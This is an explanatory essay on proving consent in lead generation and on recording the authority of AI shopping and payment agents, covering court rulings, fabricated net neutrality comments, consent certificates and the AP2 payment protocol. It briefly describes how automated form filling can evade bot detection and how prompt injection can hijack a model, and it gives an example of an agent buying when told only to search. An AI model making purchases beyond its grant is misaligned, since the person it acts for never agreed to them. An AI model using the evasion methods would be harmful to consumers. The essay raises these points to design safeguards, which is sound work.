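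The court reasoned that Congress did not define "prior express consent", so the phrase has its common-law meaning: a person must clearly and unmistakably state beforehand that they are willing to receive the call. The court also reasoned that people can be willing to hear from several companies at once. In an earlier case, it had found that hotel owners validly agreed, in a single franchise contract, to receive faxed advertisements from a company's unnamed "affiliates". The FCC had power to "implement" the statute, but the court held that this did not let it reject consent that the statute would accept.

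The FCC's concessions hurt its case. In its brief, the FCC accepted that a consumer might sometimes give willing, informed agreement to calls from several named companies. At the hearing, the judges described a person who ticks three boxes for mortgage companies and a fourth for a home repair business. The FCC's lawyer agreed that the statute would allow the fourth consent and that the new rule would cancel it.

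The FCC replied that no one should presume that consumers are willing when they face a long list of unrelated companies. It had a point, since one click above 90 hidden names is weak evidence of what the person wanted. But the rule rejected consent even when the evidence of willingness was good. The court's decision still doesn't make every bundled consent valid. A visitor to Viceroy's sites could argue that clicking "CONTINUE" to see job listings is not a clear and unmistakable request for calls about cruises.

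Insurance Journal's *Insurance Group Touts Major Victory Over FCC Rule* (2025) reports that industry and consumer groups disagreed about the ruling's practical effects. The coalition had called the rule too burdensome for businesses that need to reach consumers. A brief on the other side included comments from small business owners who were swamped with telemarketing calls but were afraid to ignore them in case a client was calling.

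### What governs at the end of 2026

The FCC withdrew the one-to-one amendment in an order of July 14, 2025 (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The earlier definition of written consent returned on August 29, according to Orrick (2025). Under that definition, one signature can again cover several sellers if the agreement clearly authorizes them.

Some courts no longer require consent to be in writing. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*, decided on February 25, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the FCC's written-consent requirement goes beyond the words of the TCPA, according to Inside Global Tech's *Fifth Circuit Effectively Nullifies FCC Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026). The customer had given a pest-control company his number so that it could "get in contact" with him. Nixon Peabody's *Fifth Circuit holds the TCPA does not require prior express written consent* (2026) reports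 that he booked inspections after the company's prerecorded calls and renewed his plan four times before he sued. His agreement was with the company that called him, so the case did not test consent that had passed through a chain of resellers.

In *Bradley*, decided on March 20, a federal court in Maryland agreed with the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Bradford* (Mintz, *Bradford and Bradley*, 2026). Both courts drew on recent Supreme Court decisions requiring judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency. The plaintiff in *Bradley* had agreed by phone to receive updated information about dental plans by autodialed or prerecorded message. She argued that this covered informational messages but not marketing, according to Mondaq's *TCPA decision weakens FCC written consent requirement for telemarketing*. The court found no such distinction in the statute. As her argument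 shows, even where oral consent is lawful, the parties may remember its scope differently if there is no recording.

The law is less certain for text messages. The TCPA separately lets people sue over unwanted marketing to numbers on the national Do Not Call list. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (August 2026) reported a decision that this right to sue does not cover texts.

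The rules on withdrawing consent also changed on November 25, 2026. Callers used to have to honor a withdrawal made in any reasonable way, but they can now designate one exclusive method, such as a reply of "stop", a keypress during the call or a web page, if they disclose it clearly. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) that opting out in response to a marketing call ends consent to all marketing robocalls "from that caller". A person who agreed to hear from 90 partners with one click may therefore have to opt out 90 times. Anyone who buys the original consent record also needs to know about later withdrawals, which the website that sold it may never receive.

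None of these decisions struck down the FTC's separate rule about "a specific seller". A prerecorded call that satisfies the TCPA in Texas through an oral agreement could still break the FTC's rule.

### Consent from people who were never asked

Bundling treats a real click as consent to things the person did not expect, while fabrication records consent without any click. The best-documented example comes from politics, where lead generators sold people's permission to send comments to the government in their names.

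In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all online content equally. The New York attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Law & Crime reported in 2021. About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded through a group called Broadband for America. The group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment.

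Nearly every lead generator on the campaign made up responses instead of finding real supporters, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Some copied names and addresses they already had on file and claimed that those people had agreed to join, Fortune (2021) reported. Most supporters were supposed to come from "co-registration", in which a website offers people a reward for their details and shows them other requests alongside it. The rewards ranged from discounted children's movies to free trials of male enhancement products, and an invitation to oppose net neutrality appeared next to them.

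One small Californian advertising company claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people, none of whom had agreed to anything. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* identifies the company as LCX Digital. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a data breach posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from comments in an earlier FCC proceeding. The attorney general also found that it had fabricated "all or nearly all of the records of consent" in at least three other campaigns.

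Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX. One of the comments was submitted in the name of a Nassau County man who had been dead for seven years. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But she found that the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs.

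Six companies settled, three in 2021 and three in 2023. The table uses figures from Insurance Journal and Law & Crime. The payments also cover other states' shares and, for several companies, fake messages in other campaigns.

| Company | Fake comments or responses in the net neutrality campaign | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
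| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | more than 840,000, received from others and passed on | $85,000 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 |

Lead ID paid two cents for each response it made up. Ifficient, an intermediary, hired other lead generators and supplied their fake responses to its client. Each resale put another company between the buyer and whoever invented the record, without adding any evidence that the record was true.

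An attorney general made these findings after an investigation, so they carry more weight than the allegations against Viceroy and Response Tree, though neither was tested at trial. Their implications for ordinary telemarketing leads are less clear. When the Insurance Marketing Coalition challenged the one-to-one rule, it argued that the FCC lacked an adequate factual basis for the new restrictions. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the rule on other grounds without deciding whether the factual basis was adequate.

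The industry can fairly argue that nobody has shown systematic faking across the trade. The net neutrality campaign involved a handful of firms, and its buyers did not face $500 in damages for every false record. An insurer that calls people from a fabricated list will make few sales and anger many of the people it calls, so it has a commercial reason to drop the supplier. The government's cases show that fabrication is easy and that a long chain of buyers can miss it. But the government chose those companies because they looked bad, so the cases don't show how common fabrication is.

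### When the person denies filling in the form

A caller often learns that a lead is bad only when the person complains. In *Mantha v. QuoteWizard*, a Massachusetts class action, Joseph Mantha sued an insurance-lead company over marketing texts. QuoteWizard had bought his details through intermediaries, along with a record that he had asked for a quote on a website. Mantha denied ever visiting the site. The case continued despite the record, and the court certified a class in 2024. QuoteWizard later agreed to settle.

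A buyer in this position has to seek evidence from earlier in the chain, and the witness may be the person who first sold the lead. In July 2018, one of Viceroy's clients reported a serious complaint about a call and asked which web page the lead had come from. The next month, one of Viceroy's owners signed an affidavit stating that the consumer had visited quick-jobs.com on May 17 and entered their name, age, email address and phone number. The other owner signed a similar affidavit after a complaint in 2021.

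The owners could probably swear that their database had an entry with those details, but it is hard to see how they could know who had typed them. In *Espejo*, the hospital's consultant could point to a private username and password. Viceroy's form had no login, so anyone who knew a person's name and phone number could have filled it in.

The person who complains may also struggle to find a company that is responsible. In June 2026, an appeals court ruled that the insurer Allstate was not liable for unwanted calls made by a subcontractor that was connected to it through a chain of other contractors (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court rules Allstate not liable for subcontractor's telemarketing calls*).

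### How a consent certificate works

Lead buyers wanted evidence that did not come from the seller, and a few companies began to offer it. A consent certificate is a third party's record of a visit to a web form. The best-known products are TrustedForm, from a company called ActiveProspect, and Jornaya. They differ in detail but work in much the same way:

1. The website's owner adds a short script from the certificate company to the page with the form.
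2. When a visitor opens the page, their browser runs the script. The certificate company creates a unique identifier for the visit, and the script puts it in a hidden field of the form. TrustedForm's identifier is a web address, and Jornaya's is a string of letters and digits called a token.
3. While the visitor uses the page, the script reports to the certificate company what the page contains and what happens on it, such as clicks and typing.
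4. When the visitor submits the form, the identifier goes to the website's owner along with the name and phone number. The owner sells them together.
5. The buyer uses the identifier to get the record from the certificate company, and may have to do so before it expires.

The record typically includes the page's address, the time of the visit, the IP address, and the browser and device type. It may also include a copy of the page and a replay of the session, where the buyer can watch the fields fill in and the pointer move to the button.

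This would have helped with several of the problems above. A site that is not yet online has no visitors, so it cannot produce a genuine certificate. A copy of the page preserves the consent text as it read that day, even if the owner rewrites it the next week. A replay of a visit to quick-jobs.com might show that the pointer never touched the word "partners", so the 90 names never appeared on the screen, and the certificate would then be evidence against the caller who paid for it.

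The certificate cannot show who was typing. An IP address identifies an internet connection, which a household or an entire office may share. If a man enters his neighbor's phone number, by mistake or as a prank, the certificate will record a visit in which somebody typed that number and agreed to calls, even though the neighbor never agreed. Checking whether the phone number belongs to the name on the form helps only a little, since a prankster can enter both correctly.

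A seller can also attach a genuine token to the wrong lead. Suppose Ana fills in a form for car insurance, and the seller copies her token onto a record with Ben's name and number. A buyer who checks only that the token exists will find a real visit with proper consent. To catch the switch, the buyer has to compare Ben's number with what the visitor typed. TrustedForm offers this comparison, which can be done with hashes so that the buyer doesn't see Ana's details. A buyer who stores the certificate without running the comparison won't detect the switch.

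Automated form filling is harder to deal with. A program with a list of stolen names can open a real page, let the script load, type in each person's details and click the button. Every certificate will be genuine and match its lead. LCX had 1.4 million stolen records and just copied them, but a more careful fraudster could have run them through a form like this. Certificate companies and buyers can look for signs of a program, such as impossibly fast typing or hundreds of visits from one address, but a program can avoid these signs by slowing down, moving the pointer and spreading its visits over many connections.

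AI agents make those signs less useful. If someone asks an agent to get car insurance quotes, the agent will fill in the form and the visit will look automated. A filter that rejects all automated visits would turn away real customers, but a filter that accepts them needs some other way to distinguish an agent with a person's permission from a program with a stolen list. A recording of the browser session doesn't show whether the person gave permission.

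### Four lessons for recording an agent's authority

Consent has to be specific enough for the person to predict what will follow from it. Few people who type their phone number to see job listings expect a call about a cruise. Telling an AI agent to "handle my travel" is as vague as agreeing to hear about "other opportunities", because it could cover almost any booking. "Book one flight to Chicago on March 3 for at most $300" leaves much less room for dispute.

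The record should name who receives the authority. Yodel could use consents from Viceroy's sites without being on the list because companies passed the records freely to one another. An agent's grant should identify that particular agent and be unusable by anyone else. Naming every store in advance is less practical, because a shopper often wants the agent to look around. As the Eleventh Circuit recognized, people can sensibly agree to deal with several companies at once. A grant can leave the choice of store open if it sets strict limits on the item and the price, and the agent can add the store's name to the record before it pays.

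Someone who doesn't profit from a "yes" should write the record, or at least keep a second one. Few record keepers are completely neutral. Certificate companies depend on lead buyers and sellers for their income, but they don't lose a sale when a visitor declines consent. An agent provider that takes a commission on purchases is closer to Viceroy's position. Its log may be accurate, but an independent record would make it much easier to believe.

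Finally, whoever relies on the record should check it before acting. Checking a small sample can reveal large-scale fraud. If half the records in a batch are fake, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all genuine is one in 1,024. The organizers of the net neutrality campaign could have discovered the problem by contacting a few dozen of their supposed supporters. Some real supporters would have forgotten signing up, but far from all of them.

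Small samples are much worse at finding occasional fakes. If 1% of the records are false, ten checks will find none of them about 90% of the time. A store that receives an agent's order has an advantage over a buyer of old leads, because it can often immediately reach the person who supposedly authorized the order. If the order is large or unusual, the store can ask that person directly before shipping.

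## Choosing the standard of proof and who must meet it

Any standard of proof will sometimes give the wrong result. A stricter standard binds fewer people to deals they never agreed to, but it lets more people escape deals they did agree to when the record of their approval is missing.

The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. For example, if a store must prove that a shopper authorized a purchase, it loses when nobody can show what the shopper told the agent. Such evidence will often be missing, because one company usually records the instruction and another records the charge. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. By the same reasoning, the burden of proof should fall on whoever can create and keep the record most cheaply.

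Three disputes help to compare the possible standards:

- **The shirt.** An agent buys a $30 shirt after the shopper told it only to search.
- **The builder's invoice.** A homeowner asks an agent to pay a builder $20,000, and it sends the money to an account number from a fraudster's email.
- **The health plan.** A woman asks an agent to look for cheaper health insurance. It switches her to a plan that doesn't cover her specialist, and she finds out four months later, when she can't switch back until the next year.

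### Any evidence that persuades

The ordinary civil standard is the most flexible, and UETA also uses it for attribution. Whoever wants to enforce the deal must show that the person probably authorized it, and can use any evidence.

This suits the shirt purchase fairly well. The store can point to the login, the delivery and the fact that the shopper kept the shirt, if they did. Few people will go to court over $30, so the store's refund policy will usually settle the dispute.

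The other two disputes are harder because the best evidence is the customer's instruction to the agent, which the agent provider holds. The provider may not be a party to the case and may have deleted the conversation. The homeowner's bank can show a genuine login, and the health insurer can show an enrollment form with the right name on it, but neither can easily find out what the customer asked the agent to do.

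Either error is possible, depending on which side prepared better, and nobody knows in advance which records will be enough. A company with a clear log has an advantage over a customer who has only their memory, so some people will be held to plans they never chose. But as the California signature cases show, a company can also fail to enforce a deal that was probably genuine because its witness couldn't explain the log.

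### A specific signed grant

A stricter standard would require the relying party to produce a signed grant that covers the particular action. Without one, the action would not bind the principal.

The law already requires written evidence for some contracts. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, a contract for goods worth $500 or more is generally unenforceable without a signed writing. California also requires an agent's authority to be in writing if the contract itself has to be.

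Under this standard the store would lose the dispute over the shirt, which is the right result. The insurer would also lose, since a grant to compare plans doesn't cover switching. In the builder's case, a grant that named the builder's account would have let the bank spot the mismatch before the money moved.

The relying party can meet this burden cheaply only if it receives the grant before it acts. Luitel, in the Fortune essay that describes the shirt purchase, sets five conditions for this kind of accountability:

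1. A verifiable record ties together the user's account, the agent at a specific time, and the task.
2. The limits are specific to that task.
3. Each company's records link to the same transaction.
4. Someone checks the limits before each action.
5. Anyone can detect a later change to the records.

In the shirt example, the provider would turn the shopper's request into rules such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", which the shopper would approve before the agent began. Every request would carry a random task reference, which each company would store. At checkout the retailer would check the provider's signed record, find the ban on buying and refuse the order, even though the agent had access to the account.

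This standard lets people escape deals they really made. A shopper who told an agent out loud to buy the shirt, and then changed their mind, could point to the missing signature. The Uniform Commercial Code has the same problem and reduces it with exceptions, including one for goods that the buyer has received and accepted. A rule for AI agents would need that exception too.

### When a record of use is not enough

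Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018, a bank whose customer denies authorizing a payment has the burden of proving that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults. Even then, the bank's record that the customer's card or login was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment.

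The EU is about to replace this rule with a stronger one. Article 55 of the agreed text of the Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the bank to prove that the payment was authorized, whereas PSD2 refers only to authentication. Even strong customer authentication, which combines two independent checks such as a phone and a fingerprint, is not necessarily enough to prove this. The bank must also invite the customer to explain what happened, and can't treat silence alone as proof against them.

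The bank has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer, it can take up to 15 business days to investigate.

The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

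"Authorized" is hard to define when an agent makes the payment. The law firm Ashfords observes in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that an agent turns a one-off instruction into a continuing one. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month without approving any particular payment. It suggests that regulators may split authorization into stages, starting with whether the user authorized the agent to act and within what limits.

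Under the agreed text, a payment is unauthorized if a third party initiates it without the customer's consent. If the agent provider counts as a third party, the shopper can get the $30 back from the bank. If the agent counts as the shopper's own tool, the bank can argue that the shopper made the payment. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records that people in the field have not agreed on a single definition of an agent. In May, Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit.

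The agreed text would work best if the agent provider were a "payment initiation service provider", a regulated company that starts payments from a customer's bank account, because the burden of proof would then end up with the company that has the instruction. Ashurst asks whether some agent providers will need this status. The bank would still refund the customer first, but it could then recover the money from the provider if the provider was liable. The provider would have to prove that the payment was authorized within its own part of the process.

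But the agreed text also bars banks from verifying the consent that a customer gives to a payment initiation provider, because the drafters wanted to stop banks from obstructing competitors. A bank therefore could not demand to see an agent's grant of authority, so the provider or the store would have to check it.

American law also requires the bank to prove that a consumer's electronic payment was authorized, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It differs in that Regulation E, which implements the act, excludes many payments from its definition of "unauthorized". If a consumer gives a card or other means of access to an account to someone who then exceeds the authority they were given, the official commentary makes the consumer fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

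The commentary uses a family member or co-worker as its example. The rule makes sense there because the consumer chose whom to trust and the bank knows nothing about the arrangement. It makes less sense for an agent provider, which could easily record the limits and whose agent can make dozens of payments before the consumer notices the first.

So if the shopper had given the agent a debit card, an American bank could probably refuse a refund that a European bank might owe. For credit cards, U.S. federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorized. Giving the agent the card may be enough to create apparent authority.

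In the builder's case, the homeowner consented to pay the builder and nobody else. A European bank would have trouble proving that the homeowner consented to pay the fraudster, unless a court treated the agent's choice of account as the homeowner's own. The bank could also prevent the loss easily, because banks in the euro area already have to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer. An American bank could argue that the homeowner gave the agent access to the account and so has to bear the loss.

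Neither system does much about the health plan. A bank can return a premium, but the woman would still have the wrong insurance.

Under the European rule, customers who approved a payment and now regret it might get a refund. Regulation E, by contrast, holds people to payments they had told the agent not to make.

### Presumptions for formal instruments

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorizes another to act for them. Most of the evidence of that authority is created when the first person signs the document, often in front of a notary who checks their identity.

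More than half of American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law. Under the act, courts presume that the signature on a power of attorney is genuine if it was acknowledged before a notary. A bank that accepts such a document in good faith can rely on it even if the agent exceeds the authority granted, unless the bank actually knows this. The principal therefore has to prove that something was wrong and must usually recover any loss from the agent. If the bank has doubts, it can ask the agent to certify the facts under penalty of perjury.

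This makes evidence easy for the relying party to obtain, but people can be bound by documents they never understood. In *Vine v. Commonwealth* (2010), a husband used a power of attorney to make choices about his wife's state pension. She had signed the power of attorney with an X in the hospital after a car accident, and said she had lacked the capacity to sign. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the pension agency could not rely on the document if it was void. The legislature later changed the law to protect people who rely on such documents in good faith.

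The uniform act has one safeguard that would suit AI agents well. A general grant of authority doesn't cover certain dangerous actions, such as making gifts, changing a beneficiary or passing the authority to someone else, unless the document expressly mentions them.

Requiring a notarized document to buy a shirt would be unreasonable. Requiring one would be more reasonable for a business that lets an agent pay invoices all year, although the good-faith rule would then protect the bank when the agent paid the fraudster. In the insurance case, a document covering "insurance matters" would probably bind the woman to the new plan even though she only wanted quotes.

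Another problem is that the uniform act requires the agent to be a person or an organization, which owes the principal legal duties and can be sued. Software can't certify anything under penalty of perjury, so its provider would have to accept the role of agent.

### When an extra approval step pays for itself

None of these standards fits all three disputes, mainly because the amounts at risk differ so much.

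Requiring the agent to ask the principal before it completes an action is worthwhile if the expected saving is larger than the cost of asking. The expected saving is the chance that the action is wrongful, times the loss it would cause, times the share of wrongful actions that asking would catch. The figures below are invented, with the principal's time valued at $30 an hour.

If there is a 2% chance that the shopper doesn't want the $30 shirt, and asking catches 80% of these cases, asking saves an average of 0.02 × $30 × 0.8, or 48 cents. Reading and answering the question takes 30 seconds, which costs 25 cents. If 5% of shoppers also miss the question and lose a purchase worth $10 to them, that adds 50 cents. Asking therefore costs 75 cents to save 48, so it isn't worth it. With the same assumptions, it becomes worthwhile at a price of about $47.

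If only one payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong account, the saving on the builder's invoice is still 0.001 × $20,000 × 0.8, or $16. A five-minute call to the builder to confirm the account number costs $2.50.

For the health plan, if there is a 5% chance of an unwanted switch and the switch would cost $2,000 in medical bills, the saving is $80. Spending half an hour comparing the two plans costs $15.

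The result depends heavily on whether people read what they approve. Someone who gets 30 requests a day will start tapping "yes" automatically. If the check on the builder's invoice catches only 1% of errors, the saving drops from $16 to 20 cents. Asking people to approve every shirt purchase therefore makes it less useful to ask them about the $20,000 invoice.

A threshold for single purchases is also easy to get around. An agent that needs approval above $47 could spend $20,000 in 690 orders of $29, so the limit has to cover total spending over a period as well. Under the Council of the EU text, customers could set a maximum per payment or per period. The bank would have to refuse any order that exceeded it, which it can do without knowing anything about the agent. If a customer raised the limit remotely, the increase would normally take effect after four hours.

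The calculation also combines costs and savings that fall on different people. The store loses the sale when a shopper misses the question, but asking it protects the shopper's money. A store that doesn't bear the shopper's loss therefore has a reason not to ask, even when asking is clearly worthwhile. This is the strongest argument for placing at least part of the burden of proof on the relying party.

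### What lawmakers propose

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) deals directly with delegation to consumer agents. Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill appears not to have moved since, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first.

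The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would give users of large online platforms a right to appoint an agent as their authorized representative. It covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The main provisions on proof are:

- **Delegation.** The FTC would write rules so that platforms can verify an agent's request for access and users can easily withdraw their permission. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific authorization.
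- **Records.** The agent would keep real-time records of what it does and give them to the user on request, except for records that the user had told it to delete.
- **Certification.** Independent bodies could certify agents. Certification would create a presumption that the agent meets its duties under the act, which others could rebut.
- **Standards.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for limited and revocable grants, for checking an agent's identity, and for auditable records.

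The record-keeping duty has a gap, because a user who later disputes a purchase could have told the agent to delete the evidence. The draft also gives the records to the user, though it is often the store that needs them. The presumption is also easy to misread, because it would help a provider show that its agent is generally well run but not that a particular shopper wanted a particular shirt.

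Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill as introduced does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The sponsor seems aware of this. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, the FTC would set up a working group to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses from fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes by agents. Luitel adds that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the store's and the payment service's records.

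In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that the technology is ready. She argues that reliable records of why an agent acted don't exist yet, and that it may be hard to tell whether an agent honestly misread what a user wanted or favored its provider. She also warns that the FTC has become less independent of the president.

Her first objection matters less for proving authority than for checking whether the agent acted loyally. The instruction and the order are enough to show that the agent broke the rule against buying the shirt, so nobody needs to know its reasons. The objection is stronger when the instruction is vague, such as "sort out my insurance".

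The logging duty in the EU's AI Act covers few of these disputes. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Lawmakers postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

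The high-risk list includes an insurer's system for pricing health cover but not an ordinary shopping agent, so the law could require logs from the insurer's AI and none from the agent that switched the woman's plan. The logs are also meant for monitoring risks and needn't include what a user authorized. A company could lawfully delete its log after six months, but under the agreed payments text, a customer generally has up to 18 months to report an unauthorized payment.

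NIST has started with agents inside organizations. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper on agent identity and authorization, asking for comments on how an agent can show what it may do and for whom, and how it can keep records that others can check. By late August NIST was reviewing the comments, according to Fortune. The proposed first project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, though the paper says later work could cover public-facing and individual agents. Companies' purchasing agents may therefore get a standard well before shoppers' agents do.

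### A standard that rises with the stakes

The comparisons support the European default, under which anyone who wants to hold a person to an agent's action must prove that the agent was authorized, and a genuine login alone is not enough. How much proof they need should depend on how large the loss could be and how easy the action is to undo. The dollar figures in the table are only a starting point.

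| Action | What should be enough | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Under about $50, and easy to return | Any persuasive evidence, including a standing grant | The store refunds the purchase if it gets the goods back |
| Larger purchases and routine payments | A signed grant that covers the amount, the type of purchase and the period | The relying party bears the loss |
| Large transfers, and changes that are hard to undo | A grant that expressly names the action, plus a fresh confirmation from the principal | The action doesn't bind the principal |

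The total an agent spends over a month should count as well as the size of each purchase.

If a relying party checks a valid grant before it acts, courts should presume that the action was authorized, unless the relying party knew of a problem or ignored an obvious one. This rule borrows from the law on powers of attorney but applies to a much narrower document. If the store saw a valid grant for a $60 purchase and the agent had private instructions not to buy, the store should keep the sale. The loss should fall on the provider, which had the instruction and issued a grant that didn't match it. If the provider can't produce the instruction, a court should be free to assume that the user's account of it is correct.

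Under these rules the shopper returns the shirt and gets $30 back. The bank has to refund the $20,000 unless the homeowner confirmed the account number. The woman can undo the change of plan, because she never confirmed it.

The most obvious objection to the proposal is its cost. Providers, stores and banks would all need new systems, and shoppers would ultimately pay for them. Small purchases would require little beyond a refund policy, which most stores already have. Most of the cost would come from the middle tier, where it is hard to predict. If checking a grant cost more than a few cents, the $50 threshold would have to rise.

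Shoppers could also abuse the refund rule by falsely blaming the agent for purchases they regret. Requiring them to return the goods removes much of the temptation, but not for meals, concert tickets or anything else that people use up. For these, a store would be wise to ask for a grant even when the price is low.

Privacy is a more serious concern. An instruction can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a planned divorce, and a reference number that follows a task across companies could help them build a profile of the user. Luitel suggests short-lived references that only the companies involved in the task can see. The store needs only the limits, so the provider can keep the full conversation and send a hash of it, made with some random data so that the store can't guess the text. In a dispute, the provider has to produce a conversation that matches the hash. But the provider would still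 store many private requests, possibly for 18 months or more. Users should be able to delete them, with a clear warning that they may lose a later dispute if they do.

Small merchants may have the best reason to object. A shop with two employees can't write software to check signatures, and may respond by blocking agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* treats liability for a disputed £2,000 agent purchase as unresolved even for merchants that are preparing for such sales. Payment companies could do the checking for small shops, much as they already check cards. When American card networks introduced chip cards, they moved the cost of some counterfeit fraud onto merchants without chip readers from October 2015. Many small shops upgraded late and bore those losses. A fairer rule for agent purchases would make a small merchant's payment company bear the loss until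 it offers the check.

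## Recording what the person approved

A store or a bank can rely on a signed grant only if its software can check an order against it. "Get me those gold sneakers if they're under $200" is clear to a person, but a checkout system can't compare an order with a sentence. Someone has to turn the sentence into fields, such as an item number and a maximum price, and the shopper then has to approve them.

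Recent proposals record approval in roughly the same way. The agent drafts the limits from the conversation. A screen that the agent doesn't control shows them to the person, who approves them, often with a fingerprint or a face scan. Software then signs the approved limits with a private key. The language model takes part only in the drafting, when the person can still catch a mistake.

The most detailed of these designs is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since revised.

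### Five roles and a screen without AI

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The Shopping Agent finds products, fills the cart and places the order.
- The Trusted Surface is the screen that shows the person the limits and gets their consent.
- The Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The Merchant prepares the order and checks that the agent may buy these items.
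- The Merchant Payment Processor checks that the payment belongs to this order, then processes it.

One company can play several roles. A language model may handle communication for any role except the Trusted Surface, which must run on deterministic code, which follows fixed rules. The other roles must also use deterministic code for their checks. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in a message hijack a model, so it treats every model as a potential attacker, including the shopper's own agent.

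Fixed code can display on the approval screen the same fields that it is about to sign. If a model wrote the screen instead, it could describe an order for ten pairs of shoes as "your sneakers".

The Trusted Surface could be a phone's operating system, a browser, a bank's app or a non-AI part of the shopping agent's own app. Who runs it affects how much the signature proves, and AP2 allows two arrangements.

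In the first, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the person a digital credential with a key. The person's wallet app shows the limits and signs them with that key. A store that trusts the issuer can check the signature without knowing anything about the agent.

In the second, the agent provider shows the limits on its own screen and signs with its own key, which it must keep the agent from accessing. This needs no credential, but the signature is only the provider's claim that the person agreed. If the person denies it, the provider will need a witness to explain how the screen works, as the employer's consultant did in *Espejo*. In AP2's documentation, the sample mandates for autonomous purchases use a provider's key.

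### Checkout and Payment Mandates

AP2 splits each grant into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. A card network can therefore check that a $40 payment to a pharmacy is within the limits without seeing which medicine the person bought.

The merchant first signs a description of the order that lists the items and total. Both mandates include the hash of that signed description, which links them to each other and to the order, so nobody can use the approval for a different order.

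Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one exact purchase. If the person is present at checkout, they review the final order and approve the closed mandates directly. An open mandate contains constraints that the person approves in advance for a later purchase by the agent. When the agent finds a purchase that meets the constraints, it creates the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates, checks both signatures and tests the order against every constraint. The payment companies do the same with the Payment Mandates.

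An open mandate must include the agent's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can use the mandate to complete a purchase. Otherwise anyone who copied the mandate could use it, like a signed check with no payee.

The built-in constraints for a Checkout Mandate are the allowed merchants and the acceptable items with their quantities. A Payment Mandate can limit the amount, the payees, the card or account, the payment date and the number of repeat payments, among other things. A merchant's software must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed. The software can then ask for the person to come back and approve the exact order.

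Selective disclosure lets the agent avoid showing every constraint to everyone. Suppose a shopper allows three shoe stores. The signed mandate lists each store as a hash of its details combined with a random value called a salt. At the first store, the agent reveals only that store's details and salt. The store computes the hash and finds it in the signed list, but it can't guess which rivals are on the list without their salts.

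This is good for privacy but leaves each company with an incomplete record. The store can show that the person allowed this store, but not what else the person allowed. Someone has to keep the whole mandate with all its salts, and AP2 doesn't set a retention period.

### A $199 pair of sneakers

AP2's documentation includes sample mandates for buying a pair of gold sneakers in a women's size 9. The open Checkout Mandate limits the purchase to one pair of this model from one store, Demo Merchant. The open Payment Mandate allows up to $200, payable only to that store and only for an order under that Checkout Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.

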